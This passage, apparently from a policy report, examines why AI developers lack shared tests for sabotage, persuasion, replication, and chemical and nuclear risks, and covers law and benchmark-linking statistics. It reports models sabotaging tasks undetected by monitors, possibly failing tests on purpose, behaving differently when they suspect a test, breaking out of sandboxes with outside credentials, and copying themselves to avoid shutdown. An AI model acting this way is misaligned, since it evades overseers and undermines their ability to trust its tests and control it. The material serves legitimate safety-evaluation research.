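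The bands would be comparable only if every developer's models were given the same tasks and graded the same way, which is easiest to ensure with a single tester. If at least two developers reported their bands in their system cards, the test would meet the definition of a shared benchmark, even though the public could never read it.

A scale with only four bands is coarse, so every frontier model might stay at "moderate" for years while steadily becoming more useful to a weapons programme. The tester could partly fix this by also stating whether each model had improved on its predecessor. Publishing a high band would be dangerous because it would show hostile governments which model was most worth stealing. The tester could delay publication until the developer had strengthened its security, or publish only whether each model was below a fixed level.

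The US government has the expertise for this, but it is also a customer of these companies and has been in open conflict with one of them. A band would be easier to believe if a second government with its own weapons experts, such as Britain's, repeated the test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the US government keeps its framework for voluntary testing before release confidential, and that neither it nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Every frontier model could therefore undergo a thorough nuclear test without the public knowing.

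## How do developers test for sabotage?

Developers publish much more about sabotage than about nuclear weapons, but almost every figure comes from a developer's own test, which no other company runs. A *sabotage evaluation* tests whether a model can, or does, secretly work against the people it works for. AI models already write code and do research inside the companies that build them, so a model could in principle hide a flaw in important software or distort a safety experiment. Google calls these code sabotage and research sabotage, and adds a third category, decision sabotage, which would include misleading the people in charge.

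Developers test separately whether a model can sabotage work and whether it does so without being told to. In a capability test, they tell the model to sabotage something and measure whether it succeeds unnoticed. In a propensity test, they give it an opportunity for sabotage without telling it to act, and measure how often it does. A model can look dangerous in only one of these tests, because it may be good at sabotage but not attempt it unprompted, or attempt it unprompted but do it badly.

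### Whether a model can sabotage unnoticed

Anthropic's main capability test, SHADE-Arena, has 24 tasks. Each pairs a long, ordinary assignment with a harmful side task, and Anthropic tells the model to complete both without looking suspicious. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the record of the work and gives it a suspicion score. The stealth rate is the share of attempts in which the model completes the side task and the score stays below a set level. Anthropic also uses part of LinuxArena, a similar test that the safety group Redwood Research built with the company EquiStamp. Its tasks involve software engineering or system administration on a real Linux machine.

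Anthropic runs sabotage tests to find out whether it can trust its other evidence about a model. If a model became too good at them, Anthropic could no longer rely on the model's behavior in safety tests or on its monitoring of the model at work.

| | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena stealth rate, monitor sees the model's reasoning | 4–5% | 16–17% |
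| LinuxArena stealth rate, with extended reasoning | Below 1% | 13% |
| Monitor in LinuxArena | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8, with the prompt Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's AI agents |
| Instructions to the model | Standard | Best result from the standard prompt and several optimised ones |

The SHADE-Arena figure more than tripled in less than six weeks, but much of the change may come from the set-up. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated search for the instructions that produced the highest stealth rates. It attributes much of the LinuxArena result to this search, which also raised the rates of all but one comparison model. Mythos 5.1 still had the highest LinuxArena rate of any model Anthropic had released, so it is probably better at covert work than Opus 5, though the table can't show by how much.

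A stealth rate also depends on the monitor. Suppose two companies' models each complete the side task in half of their attempts. If one company's monitor catches 90% of those cases and the other's 50%, the stealth rates are 5% and 25%, although the models are equally capable. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. Opus 5's successes came from a small number of tasks, and a model that always succeeded at one of the 24 and always failed at the rest would score 4.2%.

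OpenAI builds capability tests from its own code and tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported results on OAI-repo Sabotage v2 and Sneaky Sandbox Escape (a sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment). Other developers can't reproduce a test that depends on OpenAI's private code, so they can't get comparable scores on it.

Google DeepMind divides the problem into stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use the details of its own set-up). In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who must close as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. Breaking the rules is quicker, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one situational-awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices and changes a setting that limits how much it can write at a time.

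In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational-awareness tests, with 50 attempts at each. Google concluded that the model was below its threshold. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both abilities that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Solving one more stealth test would have doubled the stealth score. Google calls the approach exploratory and has not tied it to a firm rule about how much risk it will accept. The result is a year old, and Google can no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon is approaching the threshold.

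### How much depends on these results

Developers rely heavily on low capability scores. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic starts its argument about misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Google reasoned similarly about Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this might affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

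The reasoning is sound if the capability tests work, because people will probably catch a model that can't hide what it is doing. Redwood Research doubts that the tests work well enough. It argues that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, plausibly often recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic may not have got the model to perform at its best. A model with hidden aims could fail a test on purpose if it recognised it. Redwood agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model's risk, but points out that the model's lack of the abilities being tested may be the most important part of the argument for that conclusion.

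A model could also underperform for an innocent reason. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that a model might do badly because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In a test that orders it to deceive, an honest model would then look less capable than it is. Poor elicitation has already undermined Anthropic's confidence in at least one result, Claude Opus 4.6's low score on a test of how well it could choose when to take a harmful action, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

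The argument is harder to make for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, which has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors. Anthropic judges that they are not strong enough to overturn its case. thezvi agrees for now, but worries that by assessing each model as a small change from the last, Anthropic could keep relying on an argument long after it has stopped being believable. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests rather than stealth rates.

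### Whether a model sabotages unprompted

Anthropic looks for unprompted sabotage as part of a much broader automated audit. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly by hand, and ran about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model built the scenario, played the user and probed the model under test. A judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen scales, one of which covers signs that the model is inclined to undermine its users, Anthropic or anyone else. Mythos 5 served as both an investigator and the judge.

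Some sessions give the model real tools on an isolated computer, copies of Anthropic's internal code, or the beginning of a real task from its staff's work. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because almost every scale includes every session, even irrelevant ones. For example, a session about personal finances is also scored for political propaganda.

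The audit can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged nothing in 4,100 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400 (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a model would commit sabotage about 700 times in a million such sessions. Anthropic calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. It also lists gaps it might be able to close, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English.

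Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use Mythos 5.1. The model worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and did so to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. This evidence is more realistic than any simulation, but it covers only what the monitoring can detect.

xAI audits Grok with a tool that it built on Petri 2.0, a version of Anthropic's open auditing tool. Petri automates the kind of audit described above, with one model setting up scenarios for another and a judge scoring the results. xAI's version starts from xAI's own handwritten scenarios and puts the model under pressure to behave in a particular way. xAI reports how often it does.

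| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversive behaviour against users | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Subversive behaviour against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Grok 4.20 improved on both sabotage measures, but xAI doesn't give the number of scenarios, so chance could explain some of the change. The 14% comes from scenarios that xAI designed to provoke sabotage, so it doesn't measure how often Grok sabotages real users. Some of the scenarios test whether Grok acts against an operator (the business or person deploying it) whose plans are highly unethical. xAI's example is someone who intends to flood a village. Many people would want a model to resist such a plan, and others would want it only to refuse to help. Either way, resisting the plan is very different from secretly ruining an honest customer's work.

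### Why using Petri doesn't make results comparable

Petri is a tool for running audits, and developers who use it can choose different test scenarios and graders. Anthropic and xAI both use Petri, but their audits differ in almost everything that determines a score, so the results can't be used to rank their models.

| | Anthropic (Mythos 5.1) | xAI (Grok 4.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 2,100, largely handwritten by Anthropic | xAI's own handwritten set, size not given |
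| Auditing model | Mythos 5 and a version without safeguards | Not given |
| Judge | Mythos 5 | Not given |
| Result | Average score on a scale up to 10 | Share of scenarios in which the behaviour appeared |
| Leaking information to expose wrongdoing | Has its own scale | No separate figure; the sabotage audit covers action against unethical operators |

The choice of auditing model affects the results because a more capable one builds more convincing scenarios and applies pressure more skilfully. The choice of judge also matters, since a strict one may count a half-hearted protest as subversion when a lenient one wouldn't. A judge may also favour its own family of models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 marked bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. The effect is tiny but would matter more if a company used its own model to judge its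 rivals in a close contest.

Petri could still produce a shared benchmark if developers agreed on the scenarios, the auditing model, the judge and the scoring rule. Even then, the auditing model would improvise differently in each session, so the same target's score could vary between runs. Repeating every scenario many times would reduce this variation.

### What developers share

None of the main cards compared here reports a result from another developer's sabotage test. OpenAI's card for Astra and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 contain no SHADE-Arena score, and Google used its own stealth tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI don't report scores on Google's tests either.

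Outside groups also contribute to sabotage testing. LinuxArena came from outside Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Google also had outside testers check whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found it more capable of this than earlier Gemini models, but unable to complete complex sabotage consistently.

Anthropic and xAI also share a test for lying, a closely related behaviour. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. xAI used a modified version, on which the share of lies fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. Anthropic used the public questions and found Mythos 5.1 less honest than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow instructions to write things it knew were false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, if it thought they would do little harm. MASK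 is a useful check on honesty, but failing it isn't necessarily a sign of sabotage, since a model that writes a conspiracy theory on request isn't covertly working against anyone.

### Models that suspect a test

A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Anthropic's models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and their output doesn't always show it. To detect unstated suspicion, Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. An investigator model reads the results, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice.

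Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the suspicion improved or worsened the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for an effect of unknown size and direction.

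A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so and behaved well, but in other cases it decided the situation was fake and took an unauthorised action. Some bad results may therefore overstate the danger, because the model thought nothing real was at stake.

A small outside experiment suggests that the newest model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment is weak evidence because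 it took a couple of days, used one task and measured cheating, not sabotage.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline could reflect better behaviour. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also express suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so part of the decline may reflect its ability to recognise tests.

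Mythos Preview also often suspected a test in the situations that matter most. It privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this awareness rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy. Such scenarios resemble stories about dangerous AI, which may be why the model suspected a test.

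### Would the same problems defeat an outside test?

Developers have good reasons to run their own sabotage tests. The tests need a realistic environment, a model may recognise an artificial one, and published scenarios can end up in training data. An outside body could avoid the training-data problem by keeping its test private, but it would still face the other two.

Realism is the strongest reason for in-house testing. Anthropic wants to know whether its own monitor would catch its own model working on its own code, and it can only find out by testing internally. An outside body could give every model the same tasks and the same monitor. This would show which model is best at covert work, but not which company is best at catching it. Readers need both facts, so realism justifies keeping in-house tests but doesn't justify the lack of a shared one. Other developers don't report results for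 Google's customer support scenario, even though it doesn't depend on Google's private systems.

The risk of leaks is a reason to keep sabotage tests private, but not a reason for developers to run them in-house. Answers to BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online, have spread through research papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A sabotage test has no answer key, but a model that had seen the scenarios in training could recognise them and change its behaviour.

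An outside body would be better placed than a developer to keep tests separate from training, because it doesn't train the model. Anthropic states that, apart from exceptions it marks, its alignment tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, but readers can't verify this. xAI penalises harmful tendencies during training and gives no such assurance about its audit. An outside test could still leak, since running it on a closed model normally sends the scenarios through the developer's servers. The outside body would need either an agreement that the developer won't keep the scenarios or a supply of new ones of equal difficulty.

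An outside body would have at least as much trouble with test awareness as a developer does. Keeping the scenarios secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but it can still recognize that a situation looks staged. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from Anthropic's own audit, so even access to internal code and real work sessions hasn't solved the problem. Outsiders usually have less realistic material, and they can't examine a model's internal activity unless the developer lets them.

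Outside testers sometimes find problems that a developer has missed. In one of thousands of trials, a partner testing Fable 5.1 caught it retrieving files from outside its sandbox, and then discovered that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the models hadn't tried to hide it and had changed nothing outside the test.

A common sabotage score would therefore need to be reported with a common measure of how often models suspect a test. xAI's 9% covers suspicions that Grok voiced, while Anthropic's 43% covers unspoken ones that affected a choice, so comparing the two figures can't show which company's models suspect tests more often. An outside body could at least count voiced suspicions in the same way for every model whose reasoning it can read. If two models had equally low sabotage rates, the result would be more convincing for the one that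 suspected a test less often.

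## Why did these categories end up without a shared benchmark?

Sabotage tests are hard for developers to share because they need to be realistic, but that doesn't explain why chemistry and persuasion also lack a shared benchmark. No developer has published a full explanation for any of the five categories, so any account of the causes is an inference from comparing these categories with biology and hacking, where developers do share tests.

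In biology and hacking, most developers had already decided to measure the risk, an outside group had built a test, and developers could run it on a new model without recruiting anyone. Each of the other categories lacks at least one of these conditions, and no single obstacle seems to be responsible.

### What the outside builders supplied

A developer that uses SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test gets questions that specialists wrote and checked, a grading rule, and an expert score to compare its model with. The expert score is probably the hardest part to produce, because somebody has to find specialists and persuade them to take the test. SecureBio does this once, and every developer can reuse the score.

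SecureBio now has a family of such tests. The company Reflection, which published the *Beam Model Technical Report* on its first model in November 2026, used four of SecureBio's question sets.

| SecureBio test | Questions used | Human reference | Beam's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% |
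| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% |

Reflection could therefore compare its first model with human experts and 12 other open models without writing any biology questions. SecureBio also updates its tests, which keeps them useful but makes older scores harder to compare. Version 2 of the virology test has 279 questions, while OpenAI describes a version with 322, and Reflection left out the 172 that need images. Beam's 52% therefore can't be compared directly with the scores of Claude, GPT and Grok models on the earlier test.

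*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) did a similar job for hacking. It uses 40 tasks from four competitions in which teams break into practice systems to retrieve a secret string. The competitions had recorded how long the first team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, so the researchers had a human reference without running a trial. They added a working solution to every task to prove it was solvable, and published all the code and data. The best models of the time solved only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, which left plenty of room for later models to improve.

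Cybench (Zhang et al.) points out that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had similar hacking tests, but that others could not readily run them because neither organization had released its test. Anthropic and xAI both later reported results on Cybench, which was publicly released. The tests all covered the same subject, so this is fairly good evidence that release matters.

Different developers can use the same test even if its builder keeps it private. The security company Irregular doesn't publish its hacking challenges, so that models can't memorise the solutions, but it works with several developers. Reflection used 50 of the challenges, and OpenAI also used Irregular as an outside tester, though possibly with different tasks.

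FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, openly released LAB-Bench, the collection of tests that includes ProtocolQA. Anthropic used LAB-Bench to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists LAB-Bench among the tests developers commonly used. But open release also lets developers change a test, as OpenAI did when it turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into ones that require written answers.

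### Which explanations fail on their own

Dangerous content seems to be the deciding reason only for nuclear weapons, where outsiders can't write a complete test because much of the subject is classified. Biology also involves dangerous content, but SecureBio dealt with it by leaving out explicitly hazardous material and controlling who gets the questions. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, and a company releasing its first model could still run it. Persuasion tests contain little that anyone needs to hide, yet the public release of Google DeepMind's materials hasn't made its trials a shared benchmark.

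The need for human participants is a better explanation for persuasion. It also fits a difference within biology, where developers share sets of questions but not trials with people. Trials are hard to share because two companies could run the same one and get very different results, depending on whom they recruited. In Reflection's own trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival open model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

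A persuasion trial needs new participants for each new model. Experts also have to take a virology test to provide a human baseline, but they don't have to retake it for each model. The need for participants can't fully explain why these categories lack a shared benchmark, because tests of replication, sabotage and chemical knowledge don't need them, and neither does the word game MakeMeSay.

Disagreement about which threats to cover better explains the lack of a shared benchmark. According to METR's summary of twelve developers' safety frameworks as of December 2025, eleven cover biological weapons and eleven cover some form of hacking. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover persuasion or manipulation, and only Magic, a company that builds coding models, lists autonomous replication by name. A developer has little reason to agree on a common test for a risk that its framework doesn't cover.

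But nine of the twelve frameworks cover chemical weapons and six cover nuclear weapons, so being covered isn't enough to give a category a shared benchmark. Developers publish more about sabotage than about any of the other four categories, even though only three frameworks list misalignment or loss of control as a threat in METR's summary.

Poor tests may also be part of the reason these risks get low priority. OpenAI tracks a risk in its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is measurable and meets other conditions. If nobody has a convincing way to measure a risk, OpenAI has a reason to leave it out, and developers then have less reason to pay for a better test.

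Some sabotage tests probably lack a shared benchmark because they depend on a developer's own systems, but that doesn't explain every case. Reflection used the auditing tool Petri to run 16 scenarios on Beam and other companies' models, using simulated tools and services instead of any company's internal systems. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary job and a chance to weaken some control over itself, for example by switching off the log of its actions. In one, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish and began copying itself to an outside workspace. Several other models scored zero on that scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt them. Although the scenarios are imperfect, other developers could run them.

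An outside builder may be close to necessary for a shared benchmark, since organizations other than the developers built the virology test, LAB-Bench and Cybench. But having one isn't enough, because the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench and replication still has no shared benchmark.

The lack of a shared benchmark is hardest to explain for chemistry, because the WMDP questions are public and easy to run. Most frameworks cover chemical weapons, but nine group them with biological weapons, so a developer can reach a conclusion about the whole category with biology tests alone. Reflection, whose framework treats chemical weapons separately, reported a chemistry score. xAI also reported one, though its framework doesn't separate the two, so the grouping makes a chemistry test easier to skip but doesn't prevent developers from running one.

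The table combines METR's counts with the tests described so far.

| Category | Frameworks that cover it (of 12) | Can outsiders write a full test? | New participants for each model? | Needs a developer's own systems? | Ready-made test | Shared benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11 | Yes, with controlled access | Only for trials | No | Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench | Yes |
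| Hacking | 11 | Yes | No | No | Cybench | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 9, all grouped with biology | Mostly | Only for trials | No | WMDP, DualChem | Nearly: xAI and Reflection report WMDP |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 6 | Not for nuclear weapons | Only for trials | No | None | No |
| Persuasion | 2 | Yes | Yes, for realistic tests | No | Google DeepMind's trials | Only MakeMeSay, across a gap in time |
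| Autonomous replication | 1 | Yes | No | Only to use the model's real weights | RepliBench | No |
| Sabotage | 3 | Yes | No | For the most realistic tests | LinuxArena | No |

Seven categories are too few to separate this many possible causes, especially when some causes influence others. The counts also predate several changes to the frameworks. The counts fit the idea that a shared benchmark needs several conditions to hold at once, but they can't prove it.

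OpenAI's stated reasons also differ by category. It cites monitoring for manipulation, severity for putting biology before chemistry, and secrecy for nuclear weapons. For loss of control, it has defined levels of risk but calls them exploratory, except those for self-improvement. These are reasons for testing less or differently, and none directly explains why OpenAI doesn't use another organisation's test.

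### Do developers want to avoid being ranked?

A developer can have good reasons to prefer its own test. The Frontier Model Forum attributes differences in method partly to developers' resources, how capable they expect a model to be, and how they plan to release it. It also argues that different threats need different tests. For instance, a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon won't show whether it could help someone steal one. This is the industry's own account, but Anthropic's tests of its monitor support it.

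A developer that uses an in-house test also avoids being ranked against its competitors. If a common test ranked one company's model as the most manipulative, customers and regulators would ask that company awkward questions. They can't easily criticize a score when no other company has reported one on the same test.

The evidence for this motive is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If so, companies care how they compare, and may avoid comparisons they expect to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication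 of the assessment. Developers could use that influence to avoid unflattering comparisons, but this doesn't show that they do. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all publish virology scores, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on the same hacking tests, which suggests that developers don't fear rankings in general. A high score on these tests is worrying, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is capable. A high score for manipulation or sabotage appeals to customers much less, so developers could accept rankings in biology and hacking but still want to avoid them in other categories.

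A company could reasonably skip the chemistry test because it is close to saturation, so leaving it out doesn't show that the company fears being ranked. Cost and secrecy can't explain the omission, since the test consists of 408 public multiple-choice questions.

Reflection had an incentive to use common tests because it rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. To justify that rating, it has to test those models too, which it can do because anyone can download them. Anthropic and OpenAI define most of their thresholds by what a model could help someone do, regardless of what competing models can do, so they can judge a model with a test that no other company runs.

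This doesn't make Reflection's approach safer. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together. If every open model became more dangerous at the same pace, each new one could still earn a "Limited" rating. A common test helps compare models, but a company also needs a fixed level of risk at which it will act.

### What the law requires

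The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) both require large developers to assess severe risks and document how they do it. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show they comply.

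The Code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its definition of loss of control includes self-replication. A signatory must therefore consider persuasion and replication even if its own safety framework has dropped them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers all four risks.

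The Code requires signatories to run evaluations that are at least state of the art for each risk, but they can choose the method. Its examples include question sets, red-teaming, trials with people and substitute tests for classified material. Its rules on evaluation and reporting don't require a common test. In the introductory principles, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the Code doesn't commit them to sharing any particular test.

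The Code gives companies a stronger reason to compare their new models with their own older ones. A signatory can skip some of the required work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences, on relevant benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The earlier model will usually be the company's own, because the company needs detailed knowledge of it, including its weights if somebody else built it. A company can meet the benchmark condition by running the same in-house test year after year.

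Regulators can see much more than the public. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. But they must give the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, all the evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's risks. They must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could use this to work out how far two companies' tests differ, but it couldn't calculate how either company's model would have scored on the other company's test.

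The Code requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, but OpenAI's public framework defines none for manipulation. That framework is a summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may contain more. Even if the AI Office insisted on a measurable tier, OpenAI could still measure it with its own test.

The European Commission also has a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on a common manipulation test, because the Code already obliges every signatory to assess that risk.

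California's law lets developers choose their own thresholds. The clause quoted by METR requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses those thresholds, but doesn't prescribe a test. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines could make companies keep their promises, but they could also discourage them from making precise ones. A company that promised to run RepliBench on every new model might be fined for skipping it once, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

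## What can the public conclude when developers use different tests?

No law requires two developers to run the same test, so a reader who wants to know which of their models is riskier often has a score for each from a different test. Exam boards face the same problem when students take different exams. A statistical model from educational testing shows what information is missing from the comparison.

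### Ability and difficulty

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every test-taker an ability and every task a difficulty. If p is the chance of success, the odds of success are p / (1 − p). The model sets the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds, equal to ability minus difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose model A scores 70% on test A, and model B scores 40% on test B. For simplicity, treat all the tasks within each test as equally hard. The log-odds are 0.85 for model A and −0.41 for model B, so

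ability of A = 0.85 + difficulty of test A

ability of B = −0.41 + difficulty of test B

Model B is therefore more capable than model A if test B is more than about 1.25 units harder than test A. For example, model B leads by about 0.25 units if test B is 1.5 units harder, despite scoring 30 points lower, but model A leads by about 0.25 units if test B is only 1 unit harder.

The two scores can't show which case is true. They give two equations with four unknowns, so any gap in difficulty between the tests fits the data perfectly. Adding questions to each test would make the 70% and 40% scores more precise, but it wouldn't help measure the gap.

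### How common tasks fix the scale

If both tests included some of the same tasks, the models' results on those tasks would show the difference in ability directly, because the tasks would be equally hard for both. With a difference of 0.25, model B would solve 56% of the shared tasks that model A has an even chance of solving. Distinguishing so small a lead from chance would take roughly 500 shared tasks, so a handful would be enough to detect only large differences.

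A third model that has taken both tests can also link them. Suppose model C scores 60% on test A (log-odds 0.41) and 25% on test B (−1.10). Its ability is the same both times, so test B must be about 1.5 log-odds units harder. The Rasch model then predicts how each of the other two models would score on the test it didn't take.

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 34% (predicted) |
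| B | 75% (predicted) | 40% |
| C | 60% | 25% |

The link between the two tests depends heavily on model C. If C had trained on tasks like those in test A, its 60% would overstate its general ability. Test B would then seem harder than it is, and model B would seem more capable than it is.

The research group Epoch AI links real benchmarks in this way. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using models tested on several of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The links can be sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

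Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope to the Rasch formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, while a stronger model, at 143, should score only 38% on ARC-AGI. So a weaker model could score higher than a stronger one even if their tests were equally hard overall.

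The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information about ability.

Results from developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities can't be put on a common scale, because no shared task or model connects the tests. Google DeepMind's persuasion trials have results only for Gemini models, and Anthropic's influence-campaign test has results only for Claude models. OpenAI and xAI both used the word game MakeMeSay, but their models played against different opponents, which changes the difficulty.

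A link would also help less if the tests measured different abilities. The index uses one number for a model's ability, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture it. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark with images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to thezvi's *AI #195*. That is decent evidence that the two have similar general ability, but not that they are equally good at manipulation. It is even weaker evidence of how often either would sabotage its users' work, because that depends on behaviour as well as ability.

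### What "not reached" means

The developers' conclusions about their thresholds are also hard to compare, because the thresholds describe different things even when their names are similar. The table gives the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's are from the April 2025 version of its framework, and Google's category also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
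|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make and use a known weapon | CB-2: replaces the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon |
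| Google DeepMind | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | Critical: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Google separates its two levels by the amount of harm, while OpenAI and Anthropic separate theirs mainly by whether the weapon is new. Google's critical level is therefore closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, so a rating below "critical" rules out quite different capabilities at the two companies.

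The evidence for a conclusion also varies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sets out the developers' decisions on models from early June 2026 or before:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry but below Critical, because it fell short of preset scores on the tests most relevant to Critical.
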